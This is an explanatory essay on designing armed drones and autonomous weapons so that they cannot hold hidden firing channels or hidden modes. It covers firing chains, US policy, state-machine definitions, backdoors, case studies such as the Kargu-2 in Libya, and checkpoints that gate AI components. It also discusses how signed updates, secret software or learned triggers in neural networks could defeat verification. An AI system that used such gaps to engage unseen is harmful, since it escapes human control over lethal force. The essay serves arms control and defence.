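# Preventing hidden firing channels and hidden modes in autonomous weapons by design

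## How an armed uncrewed system comes to fire

An armed uncrewed system is a vehicle that carries a weapon and has nobody on board. Most are aircraft, commonly called drones. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) reports that around 40 countries possess armed drones and around 30 produce or develop their own. A human operator, often far away, watches video from the drone and decides what to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

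A government may declare that a drone only watches, or that it fires only on an operator's order and records every shot. Two hidden features would make such a declaration false. A hidden firing channel lets the drone fire without leaving an entry in its declared record. A hidden mode is roughly a way of passing from surveillance to engagement that the declared design leaves out. (Engagement means applying force to a target by firing, releasing a munition, or striking it with the system's own body.) The open question is whether engineers can build hardware and software in which neither feature can exist, and what checks would give others good reason to believe it.

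### From the camera to the munition

One example is a mid-sized drone that spends most of its time watching roads and carries two small guided missiles under its wings. The firing process starts with its sensors: a daylight camera and an infrared camera in a turret under the nose, a laser that measures distance, and a satellite receiver that determines the drone's position. These are physical devices, but each contains a small program that turns raw signals into pictures and numbers.

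Target recognition comes next and is done entirely by software. Typically a neural network, a program trained on examples rather than built from hand-written rules, marks a patch of the picture and attaches a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.87". Other programs keep the mark on the truck as it moves. Software can also do much more. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons, lists functions including acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, cueing them to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot and steering the munition to the target.

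The operator link is a radio connection, direct or by satellite. Video and status reports go down to the control station and commands come up. Software at both ends packs, encrypts and unpacks the messages. On the drone, commands go to the mission computer, which holds the flight plan, tracks the drone's current mode and passes commands to the other parts. When people say a drone "decides" something, they nearly always mean that a program on this computer or the recognition software does.

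A request to fire then goes to the weapon controller, a smaller computer that turns the request into electrical signals. It also tracks which missile hangs under which wing and whether each is in working order. Published safety advice starts to be specific at this step. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) advises people who buy and build uncrewed systems to give every weapon its own identifier and make it respond only to arming and firing commands that carry that identifier.

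The arming and firing circuits come after the controller. Arming takes off the missile's safety, and firing sends the pulse that ignites its motor. Both depend on current in a wire, so this is the first point on the route where a physical part, such as a switch or relay, can prevent the software from firing the missile. In the guide, the department advises designers to keep firing power isolated until as late as possible, so that an electrical short cannot set off a munition. It also wants the arm and fire commands to be separate messages, each resulting from a separate act by whoever controls the drone, and wants the drone to act on them only in the right order. The clause "both messages should not originate within the UxS launching platform" (UxS is the guide's abbreviation for an unmanned system) is ambiguous. It can mean that neither message may come from the drone itself, or only that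 at least one must come from outside. On the stricter reading, a drone whose software initiates firing on its own could not comply.

The munition is the last component. The missile has a motor, a fuze with its own safety features, and a guidance computer, so software is involved even after launch. Some drones have no separate munition and attack by diving into the target. They have no missile to launch, and the same steering commands that keep them on patrol also carry them into the target.

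Of these parts, only the arming and firing circuits can work without software, and a program usually controls even those.

### Who selects the target

Engineers classify weapons by how much control a human has between activation and firing. With a human in the loop, the operator approves before the machine acts. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. With a human outside the loop, the machine completes its task without needing human intervention. The Department of Defense guide calls these levels semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and autonomous.

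With the surveillance drone's operator in the loop, the software might draw a box around a truck, and nothing more would happen until the operator had looked and sent the arm and fire commands. With the operator on the loop, the software might announce that it will fire in ten seconds, and the operator could press a button to prevent it. With the operator outside the loop, the drone might fire and the operator would learn of it from the record. An operator in the loop does not always approve each shot, since under the guide an operator may also approve a set of targets beforehand.

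Under the Department of Defense directive, a supervised weapon is also an autonomous weapon, because it selects and engages targets without further input even though someone could interrupt it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) puts remotely operated armed drones in this class. Software may perform every function on the directive's list, including timing the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target. The choice must be fairly definite. An operator can choose a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is too broad. An operator who told the drone to attack any tank of a given model would therefore be using an autonomous weapon.

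The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what the system can do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what the system is intended to do. As a result, a drone with a dormant, hidden mode for choosing its own targets arguably fits both definitions if nobody admits to intending to use that mode.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people, including some in the military, believe it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who then worked on defences against drones for the Pentagon, told an audience that existing policy required him to have a human authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary on the 2012 version of the directive from the Washington think tank CSIS, says of him, "He is simply wrong." The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use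 of force" and requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons, but it does not ban them. The department's 2021 guide advises that AI should not control the functions for engaging and firing, yet it also allows a weapon to fire with the consent of a "control entity", a term that covers software, if an operator has set or checked the criteria. The two pieces of advice are consistent only if the consenting software is simpler than AI.

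This wording does not bind other governments. According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, there was no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon when the directive came out, and much of the international debate used the 2012 American definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what the term means.

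### State and mode

The 2021 guide is the closest thing in public to an engineering manual for the parts of a drone that matter here. The Department of Defense's research and acquisition offices issued it in August 2021 to replace a 2007 guide. It contains 36 precepts: nine for programme managers, twelve for operation and fifteen for design. The precepts are advisory, and a programme may depart from them if it documents the deviation and its engineering reasons. The department wrote them mainly to guard against accidents and intruders, and the guide's glossary defines a mishap as events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage. This definition excludes deliberate harm from a secret firing mode that a government builds in, so the guide's methods apply to hidden modes only in part.

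The guide's most useful idea here is the distinction between a state and a mode. A state is a condition of the system as its designers see it, and the system can be in only one state at a time. A mode is a way of operating as the user sees it, such as transit, training, maintenance, surveillance or engagement. Whether a state is safe depends on the mode. The department's example is the state "weapons armed", which is unsafe while a crew is transporting the drone or preparing it for deployment, but safe, "except to the enemy", while the drone is engaging a target.

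One combination of modes can correspond to many states, some safe and some unsafe, and the same state can occur under several combinations of modes. An operator who reads "surveillance" on the screen therefore knows the mode but not necessarily whether the missile is armed. For this reason, operators following the precepts should treat a system as unsafe until they can verify that it is in a safe state, and should confirm its state before each task. Designers should make the drone start up in a safe state, reject any command that is not valid for its current state, and notify the operator of the rejection. The drone should also be in a verifiably safe state before it changes mode, unless the new mode is safer.

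The Department of Defense directive expresses the same idea more mathematically. An "operating state" is a variable, or a list of variables, that reflects the status of the system. A "state transition matrix" is a table of which states can lead to which others. Suppose that three yes-or-no facts describe the surveillance drone: whether firing power is connected, whether a missile is armed, and whether there is a designated target. There are then 2³ = 8 states, and the matrix has 8 × 8 = 64 entries, each permitting or forbidding a direct step from one state to another. A person can check 64 entries in an afternoon. With twenty such facts, there are 2²⁰ states, slightly over a million, and the matrix has about a trillion entries. Real drones have far more than twenty. In a table that large, a reviewer could easily miss one permitted step from a surveillance state to a firing state, and somebody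 who wanted such a step could easily leave it in.

Machines that learn make this worse. The department acknowledges in the guide that they may create new states, and even new modes, as they learn, which undermines the standard methods of safety analysis. Its remedies include switching learning off during a mission and placing "deterministic checkpoints" between the AI and the action. Ordinary software changes can also create new operating states, so the directive requires testers to look for them after a change and test each one they find.

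### What the outside of a drone does not show

Someone who walks round the surveillance drone can see the missiles, or the fittings under the wings that could hold them. These show that the drone can carry weapons, but they do not show who selects the targets, because the same airframe with the same missiles can attack under remote control or under its own software. The Turkish news outlet Anews wrote in November 2026, as states put off a decision on binding rules, that autonomous weapons "are defined by what they do rather than what they look like". Even after an attack, public information does not always establish how far a human was involved.

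Sometimes only a setting separates autonomous from semi-autonomous operation. The directive has rules for weapons that have both modes, and the Department of Defense guide recommends "flexible autonomy", the ability to switch autonomous behaviours on or off after deployment without reprogramming. This lets a commander withdraw autonomy from a system that has started to misbehave. But it also lets someone give the system more autonomy without any visible change to the airframe.

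In other cases the difference is a new version of the program. Altmann argues that armed forces would find inspection of their control software much too intrusive, and that even a clean result would not last, because the owner could quickly upload a modified version with autonomous attack. He concludes that confirming in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously is "virtually impossible", and proposes checking records of human control afterwards. The argument is strong, but it rests on the premise that software alone separates the two kinds of weapon. A physical part that no program can override would weaken that premise, at least for the narrower question of whether the drone can fire at all.

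### Updates, hashes and signatures

A software update replaces the program in a machine's memory, either by cable in a hangar or over a radio link. If inspectors examine version 5 of the drone's software on Monday and a technician loads version 5.1 on Tuesday to fix a fault in the camera's focus, the drone no longer runs the program they inspected. Such changes are meant to be routine. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 directs the whole department to deliver software through automated, continuous pipelines, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. The instruction also requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review goes into service, the 2023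 directive requires proof that its makers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, so a weapon whose software nobody could alter after inspection would fail that requirement.

A hash is a short code that a standard calculation produces from data of any size. If a single bit of the data changes, the hash changes too. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by only one bit in the usual computer encoding. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to check whether they hold the same file, without either showing the file to the other. Nobody can in practice work backwards from the hash to the data, provided that the data are too varied to guess. Someone who suspects that the hidden word is "hello" can hash it and compare the result. Nor can anyone tell from two different hashes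 what has changed in the data. The repair to the camera's focus would alter the hash of the drone's software as thoroughly as a new rule about who approves a shot.

A digital signature ties a hash to whoever issued the data. The signer has two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. In a toy example, the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can then raise 16 to the 3rd power, divide by 33, and get the remainder 4, which matches the hash. Real keys are hundreds of digits long so that nobody can derive the secret key from the public one. A drone that stores its manufacturer's public key can use it to refuse any update that a stranger has written or altered, but it will accept any update the manufacturer signs, including one that contains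 a hidden mode.

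## Unlogged engagement channels and hidden modes: definitions and hard cases

To claim that a signed update contains a hidden mode, a critic needs one description of what the drone's owner has declared it does and another of what it actually does. Computer scientists often write such descriptions as finite-state machines. A finite-state machine consists of lists of states, inputs and outputs, and a transition rule that determines the next state and the output from the current state and an input. An input can be an operator's command, the time of day, the drone's position or something the camera detects.

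### A drone with four states

An example surveillance drone has only four states: off, surveillance, armed and engaging. Each step produces two outputs, a physical act and an entry in the record, either of which may be blank. The owner declares the six steps below, and declares that any other input leaves the drone's state unchanged and causes no physical act.

| State | Input | Next state | Physical act | Entry in the record |
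|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | switch on | Surveillance | none | "on" |
| Surveillance | switch off | Off | none | "off" |
| Surveillance | arm | Armed | takes off the missile's safety | "armed" |
| Armed | disarm | Surveillance | restores the safety | "disarmed" |
| Armed | fire | Engaging | launches a missile | "fired" |
| Engaging | missile away | Surveillance | none | "launch complete" |

The launch is the only output that counts as an engagement. (A drone that attacks by diving into its target has no such distinct output.)

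In the model, a hidden firing channel, or unlogged engagement channel, is any sequence of inputs that starts with the drone off and ends in a step that launches a missile but leaves that step's log entry blank. An entry that describes the launch as something else, such as "disarmed", counts as blank. If the drone logs "fired" and a technician later deletes the word, the record was badly protected, but the drone had no unlogged channel.

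A hidden mode is a reachable condition in which engagement is possible and which the declared design omits, or a declared condition that the weapon enters on an undeclared trigger. "Possible" needs a limit here, because even a drone that is off can fire after three inputs: switch on, arm, fire. So call a state live if the drone is applying force in it, or if one more input can make it do so. In the declared drone, armed and engaging are live. The actual drone has a hidden mode if it can reach some state *s* and receive some input *x* such that:

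- the state that follows is live, and
- the declared drone has no state *s*, or would have gone to a different state on *x*, or would have held its fire where the actual drone shoots.

The test for a hidden mode does not use the record, so a drone can have a hidden mode without an unlogged channel, or the reverse. Suppose the actual drone has an extra step that, on a trigger *t*, takes it straight from surveillance to engaging and launches a missile. If that step writes "fired", the drone has a hidden mode but no unlogged channel, and a careful reader of the record would notice a shot with no "armed" before it. If the step writes nothing, the drone has both. Now suppose the drone has no extra step, but the ordinary fire command writes no entry. Every state and transition matches the declaration and an operator gives both commands, so the drone has no hidden mode, but it does have an unlogged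 channel because the shot is not recorded.

A trigger can also be a sequence of events. To respond to two events in order, the drone has to track whether the first has happened, so it needs a fifth state in which it has detected the first event but not the second. The operator's screen would show "surveillance" in that state too.

### Whether anyone has to intend it

The backdoor in software security is closely related to the hidden mode. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, model it with four finite-state machines: the one the developer has in mind, the actual one, the one the user expects, and the one an analyst reconstructs by reverse engineering the program. They define a backdoor as an intentional construct that is at least partly present in the developer's machine and the actual one but absent from the user's. After the trigger, it may consist of only a single transition. Unangst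 (2017), in *Backdoor*, quotes the abstract of a paper by Zdziarski that proposes three tests a mechanism must meet to be a backdoor: intent, consent and access.

Intent is a poor test for hidden channels in weapons, though it matters when a court assigns blame. Thomas and Francillon concede that technical analysis alone cannot distinguish a deliberate flaw that looks like a programmer's mistake from a real mistake. They call the deliberate kind a deniable backdoor. None of the eleven real backdoors in their table, several of them in home routers, was deniable, because each had an explicit route from the trigger to the forbidden function. A government's weapons programme would have more reason to make any backdoor deniable.

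A machine has a hidden mode if it departs from its declaration, whether or not anyone intended it to. An honest programming error therefore counts as a hidden mode if it lets the drone arm itself. That seems right from a neighbouring state's point of view, since anyone who discovers the error can use it.

### Cases that look similar

A declared autonomous mode is not hidden, however little control it leaves to people. Active protection systems, which defend tanks by shooting at incoming missiles, are an example, because their makers openly describe their autonomy and the systems behave as described. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, identified 17 models, all built to detect, select and fire without human authorisation. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile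 only if the missile is launched from at least 400 metres away, and at closer range a person has even less time to approve the shot.

A crew can also misunderstand a mode that is fully declared. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In the account usually given, the crew brought the launchers to readiness while the system was in its automatic engagement mode, and the missiles launched without a separate order to fire. If that account is right, the system behaved as declared, but the crew did not realise that readying the launchers in that mode would let it fire. An investigator who had only the crew's testimony might well suspect a hidden mode, because the weapon fired without an order, but the manual would be better evidence of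 whether the mode was declared.

In a malfunction, a part stops following the transition rule. For example, a short circuit that accidentally sends current to the missile's motor is not a step in either machine. But if someone can cause the short circuit at will, it is an input, and if the system also doesn't record the shot, the short circuit is an unlogged channel.

An enemy who steals an operator's codes and sends valid commands has hijacked the drone without changing it, so it still behaves as its owner declared. If the enemy alters the software, the drone is no longer the machine the owner declared, and it can have a hidden mode that the owner knows nothing about.

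In an open upgrade, the owner changes the machine and its declaration at the same time. If technicians install a new firing mode on Monday and the government announces it on Friday, the drone has a hidden mode for four days.

### Two sentry guns

The South Korean company DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II, a gun turret that can watch a border, to detect people, warn them and shoot them without human help. According to SIPRI, prospective customers reportedly worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company gave the gun three modes, with the operator in, on or outside the loop. With the operator in the loop, the gun fires only after the operator types a password to unlock it and then manually gives the order. DODAAM said that all its customers had chosen the password requirement.

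Army Guide's product listing, *Super aEgis II Robot*, advertises "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety", which includes the mode with the operator outside the loop. But a weapon's owner may also make declarations about it. SIPRI reports exports to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where the gun guards air bases. Suppose an owner told its neighbours that its guns fire only on an operator's order. That would be true of the setting in use, but the guns could still enter a mode the owner had left out. That mode would be hidden from the neighbours even though the maker had advertised it. A useful declaration therefore has to cover every mode the weapon contains.

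Even the basic facts about Samsung's SGR-A1 are in dispute. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, introduced an essay on the gun by describing a robot that guards the demilitarised zone between the Koreas and can identify and destroy targets autonomously. But in the passage that Stanford CIS's *The South Korean Sentry* reproduces, the essay's author calls the reports contradictory and says he cannot be sure the gun has an autonomous function. He adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to one, and suggests bad press as a likely reason. Two years later, SIPRI wrote that the gun reportedly could only alert an operator, and that it needed both an operator and a commander. SIPRI also wrote that South Korea had never fielded the gun in the demilitarised zone and that it was already out of service.

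The SGR-A1 may have had a hidden mode, or journalists may have exaggerated what an armed alarm system could do. Nobody can apply the definition without a reliable account of the machine, and a denial is weak evidence when the owner would have issued it either way. The same problem could arise with newer turrets, such as the AI-guided Bullfrog. Janes reports that the US Marine Corps has contracted for the Bullfrog to be used on a counter-drone vehicle.

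### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries a warhead and dives onto its target. In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council (2021) that in Libya a year earlier, remotely piloted drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel described the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

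Rešlová's case study for teaching the law of war, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints an article from *The Verge*, which points out that the panel did not quite claim that a drone had killed anyone without supervision. Jack McDonald of King's College London, one of the experts in the article, accepts that soldiers could use a Kargu-2 autonomously but doubts that anyone knows whether they did. He also notes that howitzers and long-range missiles were present in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

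The Turkish side rejected the story, but its denials addressed different claims. The headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* concerns what the drone can do, while the opening sentence concerns what it did in Libya. According to the EurAsian Times, the chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel, and that the software only navigates and distinguishes people, animals and vehicles. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, who ran Turkey's defence procurement agency, says that the armed forces have an unambiguous mechanism for issuing the final order. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, adds that Demir acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology. Having a procedure for issuing the final order does not establish whether the machine can attack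 without one.

Whether the drones in Libya had a hidden mode depends partly on what counts as the declaration. If it is STM's account of the button, and the panel was right, they did. If it is the product as sold, they probably did not, since the EurAsian Times also describes the Kargu-2 as available in autonomous and manual modes. If the panel was wrong, the question may not arise. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says it is impossible to tell whether this was an autonomous attack, and warns that even examining a drone's insides will not always reveal what it can do.

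STM (2025) showed a film at a trade fair in which six later-model Kargu drones detect a mock vehicle and a group of people and divide the targets among themselves. STM advertises this capability openly, so it is not a hidden mode, and the film is not evidence about the drones that flew in Libya five years earlier.

### A drone that only passes coordinates

The UN panel also described an offensive in which Turkish-supplied drones monitored the battlefield while 155 mm guns and rocket launchers fired precision munitions at tanks and artillery. The panel did not explain how information from the drones reached the gunners.

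An unarmed drone might send a truck's coordinates to such a gun. If a gunner looks at the picture and decides whether to fire, none of the drone's outputs counts as an engagement, so the drone has neither an unlogged engagement channel nor a hidden mode, even if it sends the coordinates in secret. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* treats software that helps people choose targets as a separate technology from autonomous weapons and compares the risks of the two.

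If the gun fires automatically on coordinates from the drone, the two form one finite-state machine, in which the drone supplies the inputs and the gun carries out the engagement. The system boundary should therefore include everything between the sensor and the shot that acts without a human decision. With a narrower boundary, a government could truthfully declare that its drone cannot fire, even though the drone chooses targets for a gun twenty kilometres away. Safeguards on the drone's own firing circuits would not stop that gun from firing.

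### Who might be hiding something

The owning state is the most capable suspect. It can control the factory, the signing keys, the records and the orders to the crew. A faction within the state, such as an intelligence service or a single unit, has some of that access but must also deceive its own government. The supplier writes the software and may deceive its customer and everyone else, as Volkswagen deceived regulators with cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. The supplier may also be a victim. Thomas and Francillon note that manufacturers have unknowingly shipped devices with backdoors in other companies' code. An intruder, such as an enemy's cyber unit, works from outside.

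The last hard case is a learned component, which isn't built to a plan. Training can leave a neural network with an unintended, unobserved response to some rare pattern. If the network keeps learning in service, its stored numbers become part of the weapon's state. A small network with a million 16-bit numbers has 2^(16,000,000) possible settings, so nobody can write out the table of transitions.

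Safeguards tend to target only one of these suspects. The password on the Super aEgis II stops a passer-by or an unauthorised conscript, but not the owner, who knows it. The SGR-A1's two-person requirement stops one rogue soldier but fails if a general gives both people the order. A software signature blocks an intruder's update but not one from the supplier. If the defence ministry keeps its own copy of every firing record, a unit will find it hard to hide a shot from the ministry, but the ministry can still hide one from the world. Reviewers may catch a supplier's secret instruction by reading the source code, but they won't find one hidden in a neural network that way.

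The Department of Defense guide to uncrewed systems shows the same pattern. It covers the intruder and the learned component, since the hazards it lists include drones that obey enemy operators and drones that act on criteria they have derived themselves. Under the guide, programme offices should also ensure that nothing can subvert an authorised human command. If the owning state is keeping the hidden mode secret, its order to use that mode is an authorised human command, so this precept protects the order.

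Some safeguards against one suspect help another, because measures that keep an enemy out of a weapon's software also keep inspectors out. The guide calls for weapons that are hard to tamper with, but Kallenborn points out that encryption and self-destruct functions hinder investigators who try to establish how a captured drone worked.

### The argument for prevention by design

The case for building weapons that cannot have either hidden feature rests on checkpoints and interlocks. A checkpoint is a small component that receives every engagement command and passes on only authorised ones. An interlock is a physical device that withholds the energy or connection needed to fire until a separate condition is met. The Department of Defense guide uses "deterministic checkpoint" more broadly, for anything from an operator's approval to a program that monitors the AI while it runs. In the guide,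 software checkpoints are deterministic so that engineers can verify them.

The argument has six premises:

1. Every engagement passes a checkpoint, and an interlock backs the checkpoint.
2. Other software cannot influence the checkpoint except through declared messages.
3. Engineers can show that undeclared triggers are absent.
4. The weapon in the field is the one that the engineers checked.
5. Every engagement leaves a record.
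6. The party that has to trust the weapon can check all of this.

Premises 1 and 2 make premise 3 manageable. Without them, a trigger anywhere in the drone's software could fire the missile, so engineers would have to search all of it, including the neural network. If both premises hold, a trigger in the camera software can at most send a declared message to the checkpoint, which will refuse it unless an operator has authorised the shot. Engineers then have to search only the checkpoint, the interlock and whatever can issue an authorisation. In a declared autonomous mode, software issues the authorisation, so they have to search that software too.

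Under premise 4, the result established in the laboratory also holds at the airfield. Premise 5 addresses unlogged channels, which the first four premises leave open because a checkpoint could approve a proper shot without logging it. Unlike the first five premises, which concern the weapon itself, premise 6 concerns what others can know about it. If premise 6 were false, a neighbouring state would have only the owner's word that the weapon had no hidden features, even if it had none.

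Together, the premises support the conclusion that the verifier would be justified in believing that the fielded weapon can engage only in the states and on the inputs its owner has declared, and that it cannot engage without leaving a log entry. A weapon that met this standard could still choose its own targets in a declared mode and make poor choices.

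## A single checkpoint on every path to the weapon

The argument for prevention by design starts from the premise that every engagement passes a checkpoint. Computer security has called such a component a reference monitor for half a century. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned James Anderson, a civilian contractor, to work out how to protect such machines from a malicious user. Anderson produced the two-volume *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), and Digital Guardian's *A Tribute to a Change Agent* credits him with pioneering the reference monitor concept.

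A reference monitor is software that checks every request from a program to use a file or device against a table of permissions, then grants or refuses it. Programs must have no way to reach a file or device except through the monitor, no program may be able to alter the monitor or its table, and the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse completely. Engineers have built secure operating systems around this idea, so it is known to work in computers. On an armed drone, the monitor would check every launch request from any component and grant or refuse access to the firing circuit.

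### The three requirements in a weapon controller

On the surveillance drone with two missiles, the natural place for a reference monitor is the weapon controller.

To meet the first requirement, designers have to list everything that can lead to a launch. This includes the operator's command, the training mode in which crews practise firing, the maintenance mode in which technicians test the firing circuits, anything the drone does by itself when it loses its radio link, and urgent messages that jump the queue. The Department of Defense covers several of these in its guide to uncrewed systems. It gives the example of a drone that disables its fire-control messages during training, and it wants designers to ensure that a priority message cannot put the system into an unsafe mode or keep it there. If designers omit even one path, they cannot be sure the checkpoint covers them all. The password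 on the Super aEgis II sentry gun, for instance, does not cover the mode with the operator outside the loop.

The second requirement covers the checkpoint's permissions as well as its program. The permissions include the public keys of the people who may authorise a shot. If the drone's mission computer could add its own key to that list, it could authorise its own shots, and a correctly working checkpoint would let them through. The mission computer must therefore be unable to write to the checkpoint's memory, and engineers would have to prove that it cannot.

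The weapon controller as a whole probably fails the third requirement, because it also keeps track of the missiles. Designers would have to separate the decision to pass or refuse a command from the controller's other functions. If that decision depends on five pass-or-fail checks, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of results, and a reviewer can test them all. Only one should lead to a launch. The checks themselves compare times and positions, so the full range of inputs is much larger, but the logic is still far smaller than a neural network.

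### Quarantine zones and verification zones

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, brings a similar idea to arms control. Many experts had argued that inspectors who wanted to know whether AI could fire a drone's weapon would need to see all of its software, since any part they had not seen might contain a program that controls the weapon. States are unlikely to allow that, and the inspectors might not understand the code anyway. Mittelsteadt replies that a drone is a collection of subsystems, of which only a few have anything to do with the use of force. His proposal works like this:

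1. States agree on the functions that a human must control, such as the use of force, and on the subsystems that carry them out.
2. Those subsystems become verification zones, where inspectors may examine the code or hardware.
3. Subsystems that the owner wants to keep secret become quarantine zones. Inspectors do not look inside them, and presume that they contain AI even if they do not.
4. Either no connection exists between the two kinds of zone, or a checkpoint stands between them and accepts only certain instructions from certain sources.
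5. Inspectors trace every instruction that can enter a verification zone back to its source. If a command to fire could come from a quarantine zone, they cannot confirm that a human controls the weapon. If it can come only from an open zone that contains no AI, they can.

In his own drone example, the subsystem that releases weapons is open and the one that manages fuel is closed.

The presumption in step 3 also helps against hidden modes, although Mittelsteadt had only AI in mind. If inspectors already assume the worst about the navigation computer, a trigger hidden in it doesn't change their assessment, provided that the computer cannot send a fire command.

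He expects states to keep the operating system secret and advises inspectors to treat it as a black box. This is harder to accept, because an operating system normally controls the memory of the programs that run on it. If the checkpoint is one of those programs, the secret operating system can alter it, and the checkpoint fails the second requirement of a reference monitor. The checkpoint needs either its own processor or an operating system that inspectors can read.

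The radio raises a similar problem. An operator's command reaches the drone through a receiver and a decryption unit, which an armed force would surely want to keep in quarantine. A strict reading of step 5 would then fail every remotely operated drone. A digital signature solves this. If the control station signs the command and the checkpoint verifies the signature, the parts in between can lose or delay the command but cannot forge or change it. Signatures also ease Mittelsteadt's worry that openness towards inspectors exposes a weapon to cyberattack, because an enemy who has read all of the checkpoint's code still lacks the secret key.

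Mittelsteadt also describes a mixed version, the "centaur checkpoint", which treats different messages from the same source differently. It might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI in a quarantine zone but block a command to fire from the same AI, leaving the decision to fire to a human operator. This leaves a gap if the checkpoint checks only the type and source of each message. Suppose the operator sends the fire command intending to hit a truck, but the AI supplies the coordinates of a farmhouse. The checkpoint accepts both messages, and the missile hits the farmhouse. To close the gap, the operator's command has to specify where the missile may go.

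### What an authorisation contains

An authorisation is the message that permits the checkpoint to pass one engagement. Suppose the operator decides at 14:02 to attack the truck. The control station might then send a message with these parts:

- the identifier of the drone's left missile
- a target area, here a circle with a radius of 150 metres around a point 4,200 metres east and 7,300 metres north of a reference mark
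- a time limit, from 14:02 to 14:05
- a one-time number, 5813, which the station will never use again
- a signature over all of the above, made with the station's secret key.

The Department of Defense guide contains part of such a list. Besides the weapon identifier and the fixed order of the arm and fire messages, the department wants designers to consider a "time of validity" for every safety-significant command. The guide does not prescribe a way to establish the order, but one-time numbers that count upwards would work. For example, if the arm message is numbered 5812, the fire message is numbered 5813.

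The checkpoint needs the station's public key, a clock and a list of the authorisation numbers already used. It should record a number as used before it passes the fire signal. If the power fails between those two steps, an authorisation is wasted, which is better than one that works twice. The checkpoint itself should also load the aim point into the missile, because otherwise other software could give the checkpoint one aim point and the missile another.

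The table follows four commands on the same afternoon. All four have genuine signatures, the same target area and the same time limit.

| Time of arrival | One-time number | Aim point's distance from the centre of the area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03 | 5813, unused | 50 m | passed |
| 14:04 | 5813, used | 50 m | refused |
| 14:04 | 5814, unused | 500 m | refused |
| 14:09 | 5815, unused | 50 m | refused |

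The first aim point lies 30 metres east and 40 metres north of the centre. Its distance from the centre is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres, well inside the circle, so the left missile launches.

The second command is an exact copy of the first. An enemy may have recorded the radio message and played it back, or a faulty program may have sent it twice. Its signature, time and area are valid, so the checkpoint can detect the copy only because its number has already been used.

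With the third command, the operator authorises the right missile against the same truck, but the tracking software has meanwhile moved its mark to another vehicle. The new aim point is 500 metres from the centre, 300 metres east and 400 metres north. A centaur checkpoint that checked only the type of message would have allowed this shot.

The operator tries again, but interference delays the message until 14:09. The truck may have left by then and a bus may have taken its place, so the checkpoint rejects the stale command. If someone changes the radius from 150 metres to 1,500 in transit, the hash of the message no longer matches the signature, and the checkpoint rejects that too.

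After each refusal, the drone should take a predefined action, which under the Department of Defense guide can be to do nothing.

A valid signature proves that somebody or something used the station's key. It doesn't prove that a person looked at the truck first, which has to be checked in the records.

### Monitors, governors and joint approval

Other designs use a run-time monitor as the checkpoint. The Department of Defense counts these monitors among its deterministic checkpoints and gives the example of ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft. The standard covers complex flight software that may be adaptive or unpredictable, which engineers surround with simpler parts they can trust. One of these parts, the safety monitor, tracks the aircraft's behaviour. When the complex software is about to take the aircraft outside its limits, a recovery function takes over, for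 instance to level the wings and climb.

A reference monitor approves or denies a request before anything happens, whereas a run-time monitor lets the complex software act until it approaches a limit. The reference monitor suits missiles better because a drone can nearly always refuse to launch one safely, though it cannot simply refuse to fly. But a drone that attacks by diving into its target sends no request to fire, so a reference monitor has nothing to intercept. A run-time monitor on the drone's steering may be the only suitable checkpoint. It might, for example, prevent any descent below a certain height outside the landing area unless an operator has authorised it. This monitor would have to predict flight paths as well as compare numbers, so it would be larger and harder to analyse than the checkpoint in the example.

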